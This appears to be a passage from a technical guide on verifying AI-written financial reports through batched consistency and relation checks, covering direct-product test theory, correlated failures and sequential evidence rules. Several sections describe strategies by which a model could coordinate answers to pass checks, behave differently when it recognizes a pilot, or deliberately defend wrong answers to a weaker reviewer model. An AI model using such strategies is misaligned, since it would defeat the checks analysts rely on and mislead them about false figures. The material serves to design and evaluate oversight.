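$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5) \approx 0.80 \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^5)\Big)\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9^{20})\Big) \approx 0.45$$

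for two and three batches. A model like this would often pass a single two-batch test, and it would pass ten in a row about 10 percent of the time. It would pass ten three-batch tests in a row only about once in 3,200 attempts.

The model might also choose its table based on what is in the batch. Suppose half of the figures are for banks, and the model uses last year's column whenever most of a batch's figures are for banks. Batches that share questions are then more likely to get the same table. If the tables differ in every entry, the pass rates rise from 50 to about 57 percent for two batches, and from 25 to about 43 percent for three.

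### Why the two-batch test fails at low pass rates

A model can take this much further by having a separate table for every question. For each batch, the model picks one of the batch's questions at random and answers the whole batch from that question's table. Two batches of 25 with five questions in common use the same table with probability $5/25 \times 1/25$, or one in 125. *Exponentially Small Soundness for the Direct Product Z-test* (Dinur and Livni Navon, 2023) describes a strategy of this kind, which goes back to earlier work by Dinur and Goldenberg.

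The model does better if it ranks all the questions in advance and always uses the table of the highest-ranked question in the batch. The two batches contain 45 different questions between them, and the highest-ranked of these is a shared one with probability $5/45 = 1/9$. In general, when the batches share $t$ questions, the strategy passes with probability

$$\frac{t}{2k - t}$$

which is at least $1/k$ if they share two or more. Yet no single table explains the answers. If the analyst draws from 5,000 figures, even the highest-ranked one appears in only 0.5 percent of batches, so no table governs more than that. A pass rate below $1/k$ is therefore no evidence that the model has anything like a fixed table.

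The third batch defeats this strategy. It shares no questions with the first batch, except by chance, so the two can't both use the same question's table. The second batch can match only one of them, so the test fails.

This also explains why the three-batch test uses one small overlap and one large one. With 20 shared questions, an analyst is much more likely to notice if the instances chose tables that differ on 10 percent of their entries. But batches that share 20 of 25 questions also look alike to the model, so the ranking strategy would pass a two-batch test with that overlap two thirds of the time. A small overlap makes it harder for the instances to choose the same table.

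### What a pass rate guarantees

The theorems about these tests concern the *pass rate*, the probability that a freshly drawn test passes. An analyst has to estimate it by repeating the test with new questions and new contexts. Running a two-batch test twenty times takes forty contexts, the same number as asking forty questions separately, but the model answers a thousand questions in them.

Let $p$ be the pass rate of the three-batch test. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that if $p > e^{-k^{a}}$, then there is a single table $g$ that, for at least a fraction $p/4$ of all possible batches, agrees with the answers to all but a fraction $k^{-b}$ of the questions in the batch. The constants $a$ and $b$ are unspecified and lie between 0 and 1. The result holds for answers of any length.

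The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with $k = 25$:

1. Fix five shared questions and the first batch's answers to them, and consider all the batches that would answer those five the same way. Suppose two of these batches have another five questions in common and disagree on four of the ten. The first five are a random half of the ten, so they would avoid all four disagreements only 2.4 percent of the time. Batches that agree on the first five therefore seldom disagree much on the others.
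2. For each question, take the most common answer among these batches. This gives a table that fits nearly all of them.
3. The table might still depend on which five questions came first, as it can with the ranking strategy. But the third batch doesn't contain those five, and from the analyst's point of view it is just another random batch. If it agrees with the second batch on twenty questions, the table must fit many batches in general.

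Goldreich, who worked on the first such tests with Muli Safra in the 1990s, gives a similar intuition in his comments on *Locally Testing Direct Product in the Low Error Range*. If a model's answers are consistent on two random batches that share a certain number of questions, they should be similarly consistent when the batches share one more question, or twice as many.

For the two-batch test, the corresponding theorem requires a pass rate well above $\sqrt{t/k}$, where $t$ is the number of shared questions. This threshold is 45 percent for batches of 25 questions with 5 shared, and 10 percent for batches of 10,000 with 100 shared. If the pass rate is high enough, the theorem implies that the table fits a share of batches at least proportional to $p^6$, which is a much weaker conclusion.

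Dinur and Livni Navon extended the three-batch result to pass rates as low as $e^{-c\lambda k}$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of questions on which the table may be wrong and $c$ is a constant. Their first overlap is a tenth of the batch, and the analyst must draw from a very large pool of questions. If the pass rate is $p$, the table then fits at least $p - 4p^2$ of the batches. For $p = 0.01$ this is 0.96 percent, nearly as large as the pass rate, but for $p = 0.25$ it is zero. This bound can be very pessimistic, since each table in the two-table model fits half the batches. The result can't be extended to much lower pass rates, because a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random, without any table, passes a test with 25 comparisons once in about 34 million attempts.

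When the pass rate is close to 1, a single table must fit almost all the answers. When the pass rate is low, *Characterizing Direct Product Testing via Coboundary Expansion* (2023) points out that the test guarantees only a table that fits a small share of the batches, and fits those imperfectly. The fit can be imperfect because the comparison can miss small errors. Suppose each batch of 25 answers contains one wrong answer in a random place. The two-batch test misses both errors $(20/25)^2$, or 64 percent, of the time, although no table fits more than 24 of the answers in a typical batch.

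An analyst should therefore look for a high pass rate. A low rate may prove that some table exists, but the model could still be coordinating its answers in every batch that the table doesn't fit. Even a perfect pass rate is not evidence that the figures are right, because a model that always reads last year's column passes every time.

### Checking the relations and the overlap together

To catch a false table, the analyst also has to check relations between its entries. Impagliazzo and colleagues combine both checks in a design they call *Verifier Y*, which needs only two batches. Each relation it checks links two figures. For instance, the closing cash on the cash flow statement has to equal the cash on the balance sheet.

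1. The analyst picks about $\sqrt{k}$ figures at random. For each one, the analyst picks a random relation that contains it for the first batch, and independently picks another for the second.
2. The analyst fills each batch up to $k$ relations with others drawn at random, and mixes them.
3. Two instances in separate contexts each give both figures for every relation in their batch.
4. The report passes if the added relations all hold and both instances give the same values for the figures picked in the first step.

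The overlap is harder to recognize here than in the two-batch test, because the same figure usually appears in a different relation in each batch. The design is essentially the miss-match game of Feige and Kilian, as Impagliazzo and colleagues found, but they proved a much better bound for it. If every table containing the false claim breaks at least a fraction $\delta$ of the relations, a false report passes with probability at most

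$$e^{-c\delta\sqrt{k}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$, provided this bound is below 1/4. The answer length doesn't appear.

The proof has to consider only two batches. Two batches can't establish that the model has a single table when the pass rate is low, but the proof requires only that the answers come from *some* table that the model chose without knowing the other relations in the second batch. Switching among several false tables doesn't help the model, because each of them breaks at least a fraction $\delta$ of the relations.

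A false report could pass in three ways. First, the first instance's values for the shared figures might be unusual ones that few other batches would repeat, but then the second instance seldom matches them. Second, many batches might repeat those values and still disagree elsewhere. This is rare, for the reason given in the first step of the earlier proof. That leaves the case where the second instance answers almost entirely from one table. The table breaks at least a fraction $\delta$ of all relations, and almost certainly at least $\delta/2$ of the random ones in the batch. The instance's departures from the table can repair at most $5\delta/16$ of them, which leaves

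$$\frac{\delta}{2} - \frac{5\delta}{16} = \frac{3\delta}{16}$$

With $\delta = 0.3$, about 5.6 percent of the added relations are still broken, so the report fails.

The square root makes the bound improve slowly, so cutting the chance of passing from 10 percent to 1 percent takes four times as many relations. Rao's bound for projection games has $\delta^2 k$ in the exponent instead of $\delta\sqrt{k}$, and Impagliazzo and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is never better. The term $\delta^2 k$ is the square of $\delta\sqrt{k}$, so it is larger whenever $\delta\sqrt{k}$ exceeds 1, which is roughly when either bound starts to be useful. The proof by Impagliazzo and colleagues also seems to need more than $1/\delta^2$ relations in each batch, which means at least 12 for $\delta = 0.3$ and more than 10,000 for $\delta = 0.01$. Dinur and Livni Navon report that their results improve the smallest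 error this kind of design can reach from about $e^{-\sqrt{k}}$ to about $e^{-k}$.

An analyst can't use this to calculate a batch size because the constants are unknown. The design is useful in practice because it helps tell two problems apart. Broken relations indicate wrong figures, while mismatches in the overlap indicate that the answers vary with the batch or from one run to the next.

### Allowing for variation between runs

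Honest models fail these tests too, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has one correct table but departs from it in 2 percent of its answers, independently and never in the same way twice. Two instances agree on a given question with probability $0.98^2 \approx 0.96$. They agree on all five shared questions about 82 percent of the time, and the model passes all 25 comparisons of the three-batch test only 36 percent of the time.

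The table gives the pass rates for batches of 25 questions.

| How the model answers | Two-batch test | Three-batch test |
|---|---|---|
| From one table, without slips | 100% | 100% |
| From one table, with 2% random slips | 82% | 36% |
| From two tables that differ on 10% of questions, chosen at random | 80% | 45% |
| From two tables that differ everywhere, chosen at random | 50% | 25% |
| From two tables that differ everywhere, chosen by the share of banks in the batch | 57% | 43% |
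| From the table of the highest-ranked question | 11% | 0% |

The honest model does worse on the three-batch test than the model that switches between two similar tables. As Impagliazzo and colleagues note, the theorems allow for this kind of randomness. But the theorems only describe what follows if a model passes often, and don't guarantee that an honest model will do so.

The analyst should first measure how much answers vary between runs by sending identical batches, with the questions in the same order, to pairs of fresh contexts and counting how often the answers differ. The analyst should then count how often answers to shared questions differ when the rest of the batch changes. If both rates are about 4 percent, the other questions have no visible effect on average. If the first rate is 4 percent and the second is 12 percent, most of the disagreement in the second comparison comes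 from the rest of the batch or from the order of the questions. Sending the same batch in a different order separates these two causes. Robinson's grouping experiment used a similar comparison.

This comparison can miss a model that picks between two tables of answers at random, because the model does so even when the batches are identical. If the tables differ on 10 percent of the questions, its answers to the shared questions differ 5 percent of the time whether or not the rest of the batch changes, so the other questions seem to have no effect. The differences are clustered, however. When the model answers identical batches of 25 questions, about 54 percent of the pairs have no differences, and the others have several. If the differences were independent and occurred at the same overall rate, only about 28 percent of pairs would have none. The analyst should therefore record the number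 of differences in each pair as well as the total.

Some variation is easy to remove. A program can convert every figure to the same unit and sign convention before comparing answers, so that "3,145 million" and "3.145 billion" count as equal. But it shouldn't guess the intended unit when an answer is a thousand times too large, because a misread scale is one of the errors the analyst is looking for. The analyst can also reduce the randomness in the model's choice of words, if the software allows it.

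Because some variation remains, the test has to tolerate some mismatches. Theorists sometimes need such a test for other reasons. *Optimal PSPACE-hardness of Approximating $q$-CSP Reconfiguration* (2026), for example, requires one that accepts answers close to a single table and relates the pass rate to how close they are. Impagliazzo and colleagues also give a version of Verifier Y that accepts when at least about 90 percent of the added relations hold. For $\delta = 0.3$, allowing about 10 percent of the relations to break is too lenient for the argument above, which guarantees only that at least 5.6 percent of them break.

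Allowing mismatches makes it harder to tell the models in the table apart. If the analyst allows one mismatch among the five shared questions, the honest model that slips on 2 percent of its answers passes the two-batch test 99 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, but the model with two similar tables passes 96 percent of the time instead of 80. Reducing the variation first is better where possible, because the analyst can then set a stricter pass rule without rejecting many honest reports.

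## Setting the pass rule and counting effective checks

Even a model that reads every filing carefully will sometimes fail a check, so the analyst has to decide how many failures to accept. Most guarantees for batches assume the strictest rule, which accepts a report only if every check passes. If an honest model passes each check 97 percent of the time, it passes all 44 checks with probability $0.97^{44}$, or about 26 percent. The strict rule would then reject almost three out of four true reports.

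### Allowing some checks to fail

A *threshold* rule accepts the report if the number of failures stays at or below a limit $f$ that the analyst sets in advance. Suppose the analyst runs 200 checks. A true report passes each one 97 percent of the time and a false report 90 percent of the time, so the analyst expects about 6 failures from a true report and 20 from a false one. If the results are independent and each check fails with probability $q$, the chance of acceptance is

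$$\sum_{j=0}^{f} \binom{200}{j} q^j (1-q)^{200-j}$$

with $q = 0.03$ for a true report and $q = 0.1$ for a false one.

| Failures allowed out of 200 | True reports rejected | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | less than one in a billion |
| 10 | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 11 | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 3.2% |

An analyst who wants to accept at most 1 percent of false reports would allow 10 failures and reject 4 percent of true reports. With 250 checks and up to 14 failures allowed, both error rates fall just below 1 percent.

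The last column holds when every check uses fresh instances, or when the same two instances get one pair of questions at a time. It holds even in a single batch if the questions are drawn independently and have known answers.

### What coordination can do to a threshold

When two instances answer all 200 checks in one batch, their failures can coincide. At most 180 checks pass on average, and from this average alone we can conclude only that the probability of 190 or more passing is at most $180/190$, or about 95 percent. Under the strict rule, which requires all 200 to pass, the same argument gives a limit of 90 percent, so tolerating up to 10 failures makes this worst-case guarantee slightly weaker.

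Rao proved that in long enough batches, coordinating provers cannot keep their pass rate above the value of a single check. Let the value be $1-\varepsilon$, let the answers take $c$ bits, and let $\delta$ be the margin between the value and the threshold. The chance that more than a fraction $1-\varepsilon+\delta$ of $n$ checks pass is at most

$$2\left(1 - \frac{\delta/2}{1-\varepsilon+3\delta/4}\right)^{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\alpha\,\delta^2 n}{c - \log(1-\varepsilon+\delta/4)}$$

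where $\alpha$ is a constant that is the same for every game.

The proof considers a small random group of $t$ checks within the batch. Suppose $1-\varepsilon = 0.9$ and the provers pass at least 95 percent of the batch with probability $P$. Then they pass all $t$ checks with probability at least about $P \times 0.95^t$. But passing some checks in a large batch gives the provers little help with the others, and Rao shows that for a suitable $t$ they pass the whole group with probability at most $2 \times 0.9125^t$. Together, these bounds imply that $P$ is at most about $2\,(0.9125/0.95)^t$, which shrinks as the batch and the group grow.

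The constants in Rao's proof make this bound only a qualitative guide. With ten-bit answers and a threshold of 95 percent, it takes about 8 billion checks to bring the bound down to 1 percent. With 200 checks the bound is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. Rao did not try to optimize the constants and notes that the bound need not depend on answer length for projection games such as the accounts check, but the proof would still require hundreds of millions of checks.

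The margin also matters more than it does for independent checks. *Reductions to IID in Device-independent Quantum Information Processing* (2018) explains that the exponent for independent checks grows with $\delta^2$, so halving the margin requires four times as many checks. In Rao's bound, the exponent grows with $\delta^3$ when the margin is small, so halving the margin requires eight times as many. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy* (Jain, 2026) extended the result to provers who share entangled quantum particles, again with an unspecified constant.

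The analyst can use the theorem to set the threshold. It has to be below the rate at which honest models pass and above the value of a single check, because provers who treat every check separately already pass that share of checks on average.

### When failures come in clusters

The analyst can also model the dependence that a real AI system shows, which lies between full independence and the worst case. The *beta-binomial* model assumes that each batch has its own pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the checks within the batch are independent given that rate. Its two parameters are the mean pass rate and the correlation $\rho$ between two checks in the same batch.

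Suppose a false report has a mean pass rate of 0.9 and $\rho = 1/11$. Two checks from the same batch then both pass 81.8 percent of the time instead of 81 percent, a difference that few people would notice. Over a whole batch it becomes large. These numbers correspond to a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1, and the chance of passing all $n$ checks is

$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{10}{11} \times \cdots \times \frac{8+n}{9+n} = \frac{9}{9+n}$$

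Each factor is the chance of passing the next check after passing all the earlier ones. It rises with every pass, because a run of passes makes it more likely that this batch has a high pass rate. After 44 passes, the chance of passing the next check is 98 percent, so another pass adds very little evidence. At $n = 44$, the formula gives a 17 percent chance of passing every check, compared with 1 percent if the checks were independent. It takes 891 checks to bring that chance down to 1 percent.

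A threshold does even worse. If all 200 checks are in one batch and the analyst allows 10 failures, a false report passes 39 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent if the checks were independent. Making the batch longer barely helps, because 37 percent of batches have an underlying pass rate above 95 percent. Rao's theorem implies that longer batches must eventually help if the value of a single check is 0.9, but its constants don't guarantee this for any batch of practical size. The rule also rejects more true reports. If a true report passes 97 percent of checks with the same correlation, the rule rejects it about 19 percent of the time instead of 4 percent.

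Unanimous results are far more common in real data than they would be if the models' errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families classified how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges of the same quality.

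The beta distribution is itself an assumption, and the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a whole batch passes. Here are three models of a false report, all with a mean pass rate of 0.9 and a correlation of 1/11:

| How the pass rate varies between batches | Chance of passing all 44 checks |
|---|---|
| 1 percent of batches fail every check, and the rest have a pass rate of 91 percent | 1.5% |
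| Beta distribution | 17% |
| 45 percent of batches pass every check, and the rest have a pass rate of 82 percent | 45% |

In the last row, adding more checks never brings the chance below 45 percent. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with panels of AI judges. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority verdicts became less reliable. The analyst should therefore look at how many checks fail in each batch as well as at the correlation.

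A model's measured pass rate can vary widely from problem to problem. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same product formula to 16 models that each tried 99 programming problems five times. The fitted distributions put most of their weight near 0 and 1, so a model usually solved a given problem either almost every time or almost never.

### More contexts or longer batches

The *design effect* measures how much a correlation reduces the information in a set of checks. For batches of size $m$, it is

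$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

This is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the overall pass rate. Dividing the number of checks by it gives the effective number of independent checks. Hossain and colleagues use the same formula to calculate the effective number of judges.

With $\rho = 1/11$, a batch of 44 checks has a design effect of 4.9 and is equivalent to about 9 independent checks. A batch of 200 is equivalent to 10.5, and no batch, however long, counts as more than $1/\rho$, or 11. Adding batches run in fresh contexts has no such limit, because each batch draws its own pass rate. Four batches of 50 are equivalent to about 37 independent checks. Doubling the length of each batch raises this only to 40, while doubling the number of batches raises it to 73.

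The table shows the effect of dividing the same 200 checks in different ways. The pass rule allows up to 10 failures in total, and the false report follows the beta-binomial model.

| Arrangement | Design effect | Effective checks | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 batch of 200 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 39% |
| 4 batches of 50 | 5.5 | 37 | 17% |
| 20 batches of 10 | 1.8 | 110 | 3.6% |
| 200 single checks | 1 | 200 | 0.8% |

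The new contexts need new questions, because a model that misreads a table row in one context will probably misread it in the next. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge each of 250 answers to reasoning problems ten times. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgments of the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten judgments were therefore worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and for those models no number of repetitions could have been worth more than two.

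### Measuring the correlation in a pilot

An analyst can't take the correlation from another study, because it depends on the model, the filings and the checks. A pilot on accounts with known figures can estimate it:

1. The analyst plants a false figure in each of several dozen correct reports and has a program adjust the other entries so that few sums break. Unaltered reports serve as the true ones.
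2. The analyst gives the instances the filing and the report and tells them to get the report accepted. Without this instruction, an honest model would simply contradict the false figure, and the pilot would measure how well the checks catch accidental errors.
3. For each report, the analyst draws one list of checks and runs every check with fresh instances. The analyst then runs the same checks in batches of, say, 10 and 40, and repeats everything with several random seeds.
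4. For each batch size, the analyst computes the correlation from the pass rates of the batches, separately for true and false reports.

If $\bar p$ is the overall pass rate and $s^2$ is the variance of the pass rates between batches, the estimates are

$$\text{design effect} = \frac{s^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)/m}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{design effect} - 1}{m - 1}$$

With batches of 10 and $\bar p = 0.9$, batch pass rates would have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points if the checks were independent. If the observed standard deviation is 12.8 points, the design effect is 1.8 and $\rho$ is about 0.09.

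Some of this correlation may have a source other than the shared context. Some false reports are easier to defend than others, so results on the same report are correlated even when every check has its own context. Robinson handled a similar problem by sorting the answers from separate requests into the same groups of ten that the batched requests had used. The analyst can group the single checks in the same way, and any correlation in the real batches beyond that in these artificial ones comes from the shared context. Robinson also discarded a whole request if any part of it was malformed, and flagged conditions in which fewer than 99 percent of requests were valid. In a cross-check, it is safer to count a malformed reply as a failure.

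The estimate needs a confidence interval, usually computed with the bootstrap, which draws whole reports at random with replacement, recomputes the correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. Drawing individual checks instead would ignore the dependence that the pilot is meant to measure. At the median correlation in Zhang and Martinez's data, treating ten judgments as independent made the standard error 2.7 times too small. Hossain and colleagues found significant differences in 79 percent of one set of comparisons when they counted every judge's vote separately, but in only 52 percent when they counted each judged pair once.

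The intervals are likely to be wide. With 60 batches of 10, each from a different report, a measured correlation of 0.09 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.17. With 240 batches, the interval would be about 0.05 to 0.13. The analyst should plan with the upper end of the interval. At a correlation of 0.17, twenty batches of 10 are equivalent to 79 independent checks, compared with 110 at 0.09.

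To choose a batch size, the analyst weighs the correlation against the cost of reading the filing again. If the filing has $c$ tokens and each question has $q$, the size that uses the fewest tokens per effective check is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{q} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

For a filing of 100,000 tokens, questions of 70 tokens and $\rho = 1/11$, this is about 120. But much smaller batches give most of the saving. Each instance reads about 100,000 tokens per effective check with single questions, 18,000 with batches of 10, 12,000 with batches of 40 and 11,000 with batches of 120. Since the correlation is uncertain and may be higher in longer batches, a batch of 10 to 40 questions seems sensible. The analyst can then set the threshold and test it on planted reports that the pilot did not use.

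The analyst should repeat the pilot whenever the model or its settings change. In Robinson's survey experiment, batching distorted one model's answers about twice as much as the other's. Robinson also raised the temperature to 1.5, which makes the choice of words more random. The effect remained for Llama, but so many of Qwen's batched answers became invalid that Robinson could not estimate the effect for Qwen.

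### A model that coordinates only when it matters

A strategic model may recognize the pilot and behave differently in it, so a correlation measured on planted errors does not bound what such a model can do. Even if the model defends the planted reports as instructed, the pilot tests only the strategies it finds, and better ones may exist. The pilot is therefore more useful for ruling batches out than for approving them. A high correlation is a good reason to use smaller batches, but a low one is evidence only about models that behave the same way in the pilot and in use.

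Against a strategic model, only the worst-case bounds hold. Under the strict rule, a false report passes a batch of any size with probability at most 0.9. If the analyst uses fresh instances for each of $b$ batches, a false report passes them all with probability at most $0.9^b$, so it takes 44 batches to get below 1 percent. The theorems on repetition don't improve this bound for batches this small, so the guarantee depends on the number of batches, not their length. Longer batches also make honest models fail the strict rule more often. A model that passes 97 percent of single checks passes all ten in a batch only 74 percent of the time.

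### Evidence without independent rounds

An analyst who can ask the questions one at a time doesn't need to estimate a correlation. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions a more capable model about a claim and may make mistakes when checking the replies. Its guarantees do not assume that the rounds are independent.

The reviewer keeps an evidence value that starts at 1. Suppose a false claim passes the next check with probability at most $\bar q$, whatever has happened so far. Each passed check multiplies the evidence by $1/\bar q$, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts once the evidence reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

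If the claim is false and $\bar q = 0.9$, each check multiplies the evidence by $1/0.9$ at most 90 percent of the time and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the evidence cannot grow on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never becomes negative, it reaches 100 with probability at most 1 percent. For $\delta = 0.01$, the analyst therefore needs 44 passes in a row to reach 100, the same number as with independent checks.

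The reviewer's own mistakes enter through $\bar q$. If a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and the reviewer executes it correctly with probability at least $c$, then

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

An analyst who compares figures correctly 90 percent of the time has $\bar q = 0.91$ and needs 49 passes. Weak checks need many more passes. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, a reviewer tests whether a conference schedule has a conflict by checking random requirements from a list of 100. With the same 90 percent accuracy and $\delta = 0.05$, the reviewer needs more than 300 passes.

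The reviewer can also follow up on suspicious replies, as long as each round has a fixed chance of using a randomly drawn check. If half the questions are drawn at random and the follow-ups catch nothing, the bound rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and 90 passes are enough.

This rule has the same weakness as any strict rule, because a true claim must pass every round. Zhang and colleagues show that the target rate for accepting false claims sets a minimum review length, the target rate for accepting true claims sets a maximum, and sometimes no length meets both. If an honest model passes 97 percent of checks, the analyst can use at most three and still accept 90 percent of true reports. To keep false acceptances at 1 percent, each of the three checks would have to catch a false report more than 78 percent of the time.

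The same argument about averages also works for a more forgiving rule, a standard one in sequential testing. Instead of rejecting at the first failure, the analyst multiplies the evidence by $0.97/0.9$ after a pass and by $0.03/0.1$ after a failure. For a false report that passes 90 percent of the time, the average factor is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.97}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.03}{0.1} = 1$$

so the evidence again reaches 100 with probability at most 1 percent. The analyst accepts after 62 passes if nothing fails, and needs about 16 more passes for each failure. An honest model that passes 97 percent of checks gets there after roughly 126 checks on average.

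An analyst can apply this rule to batches only by treating each whole batch as one round, not by counting the checks inside it separately. The theorem allows dependent checks, but the bound on the next check must hold after every possible history. In Feige's game, winning the first copy guarantees winning the second, so no bound below 1 holds for the second copy.

The bound also has to come from the design of the check. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model played the reviewer and chose its own questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 deliberately defended wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of the answers, or 18 when Sonnet knew the reviewer was a smaller model. On a harder test without deliberate deception, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without revision, but only 25 percent of the correct ones. The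 chance that Haiku's questions would expose a wrong answer was unknown, so the guarantees did not apply to its verdicts.
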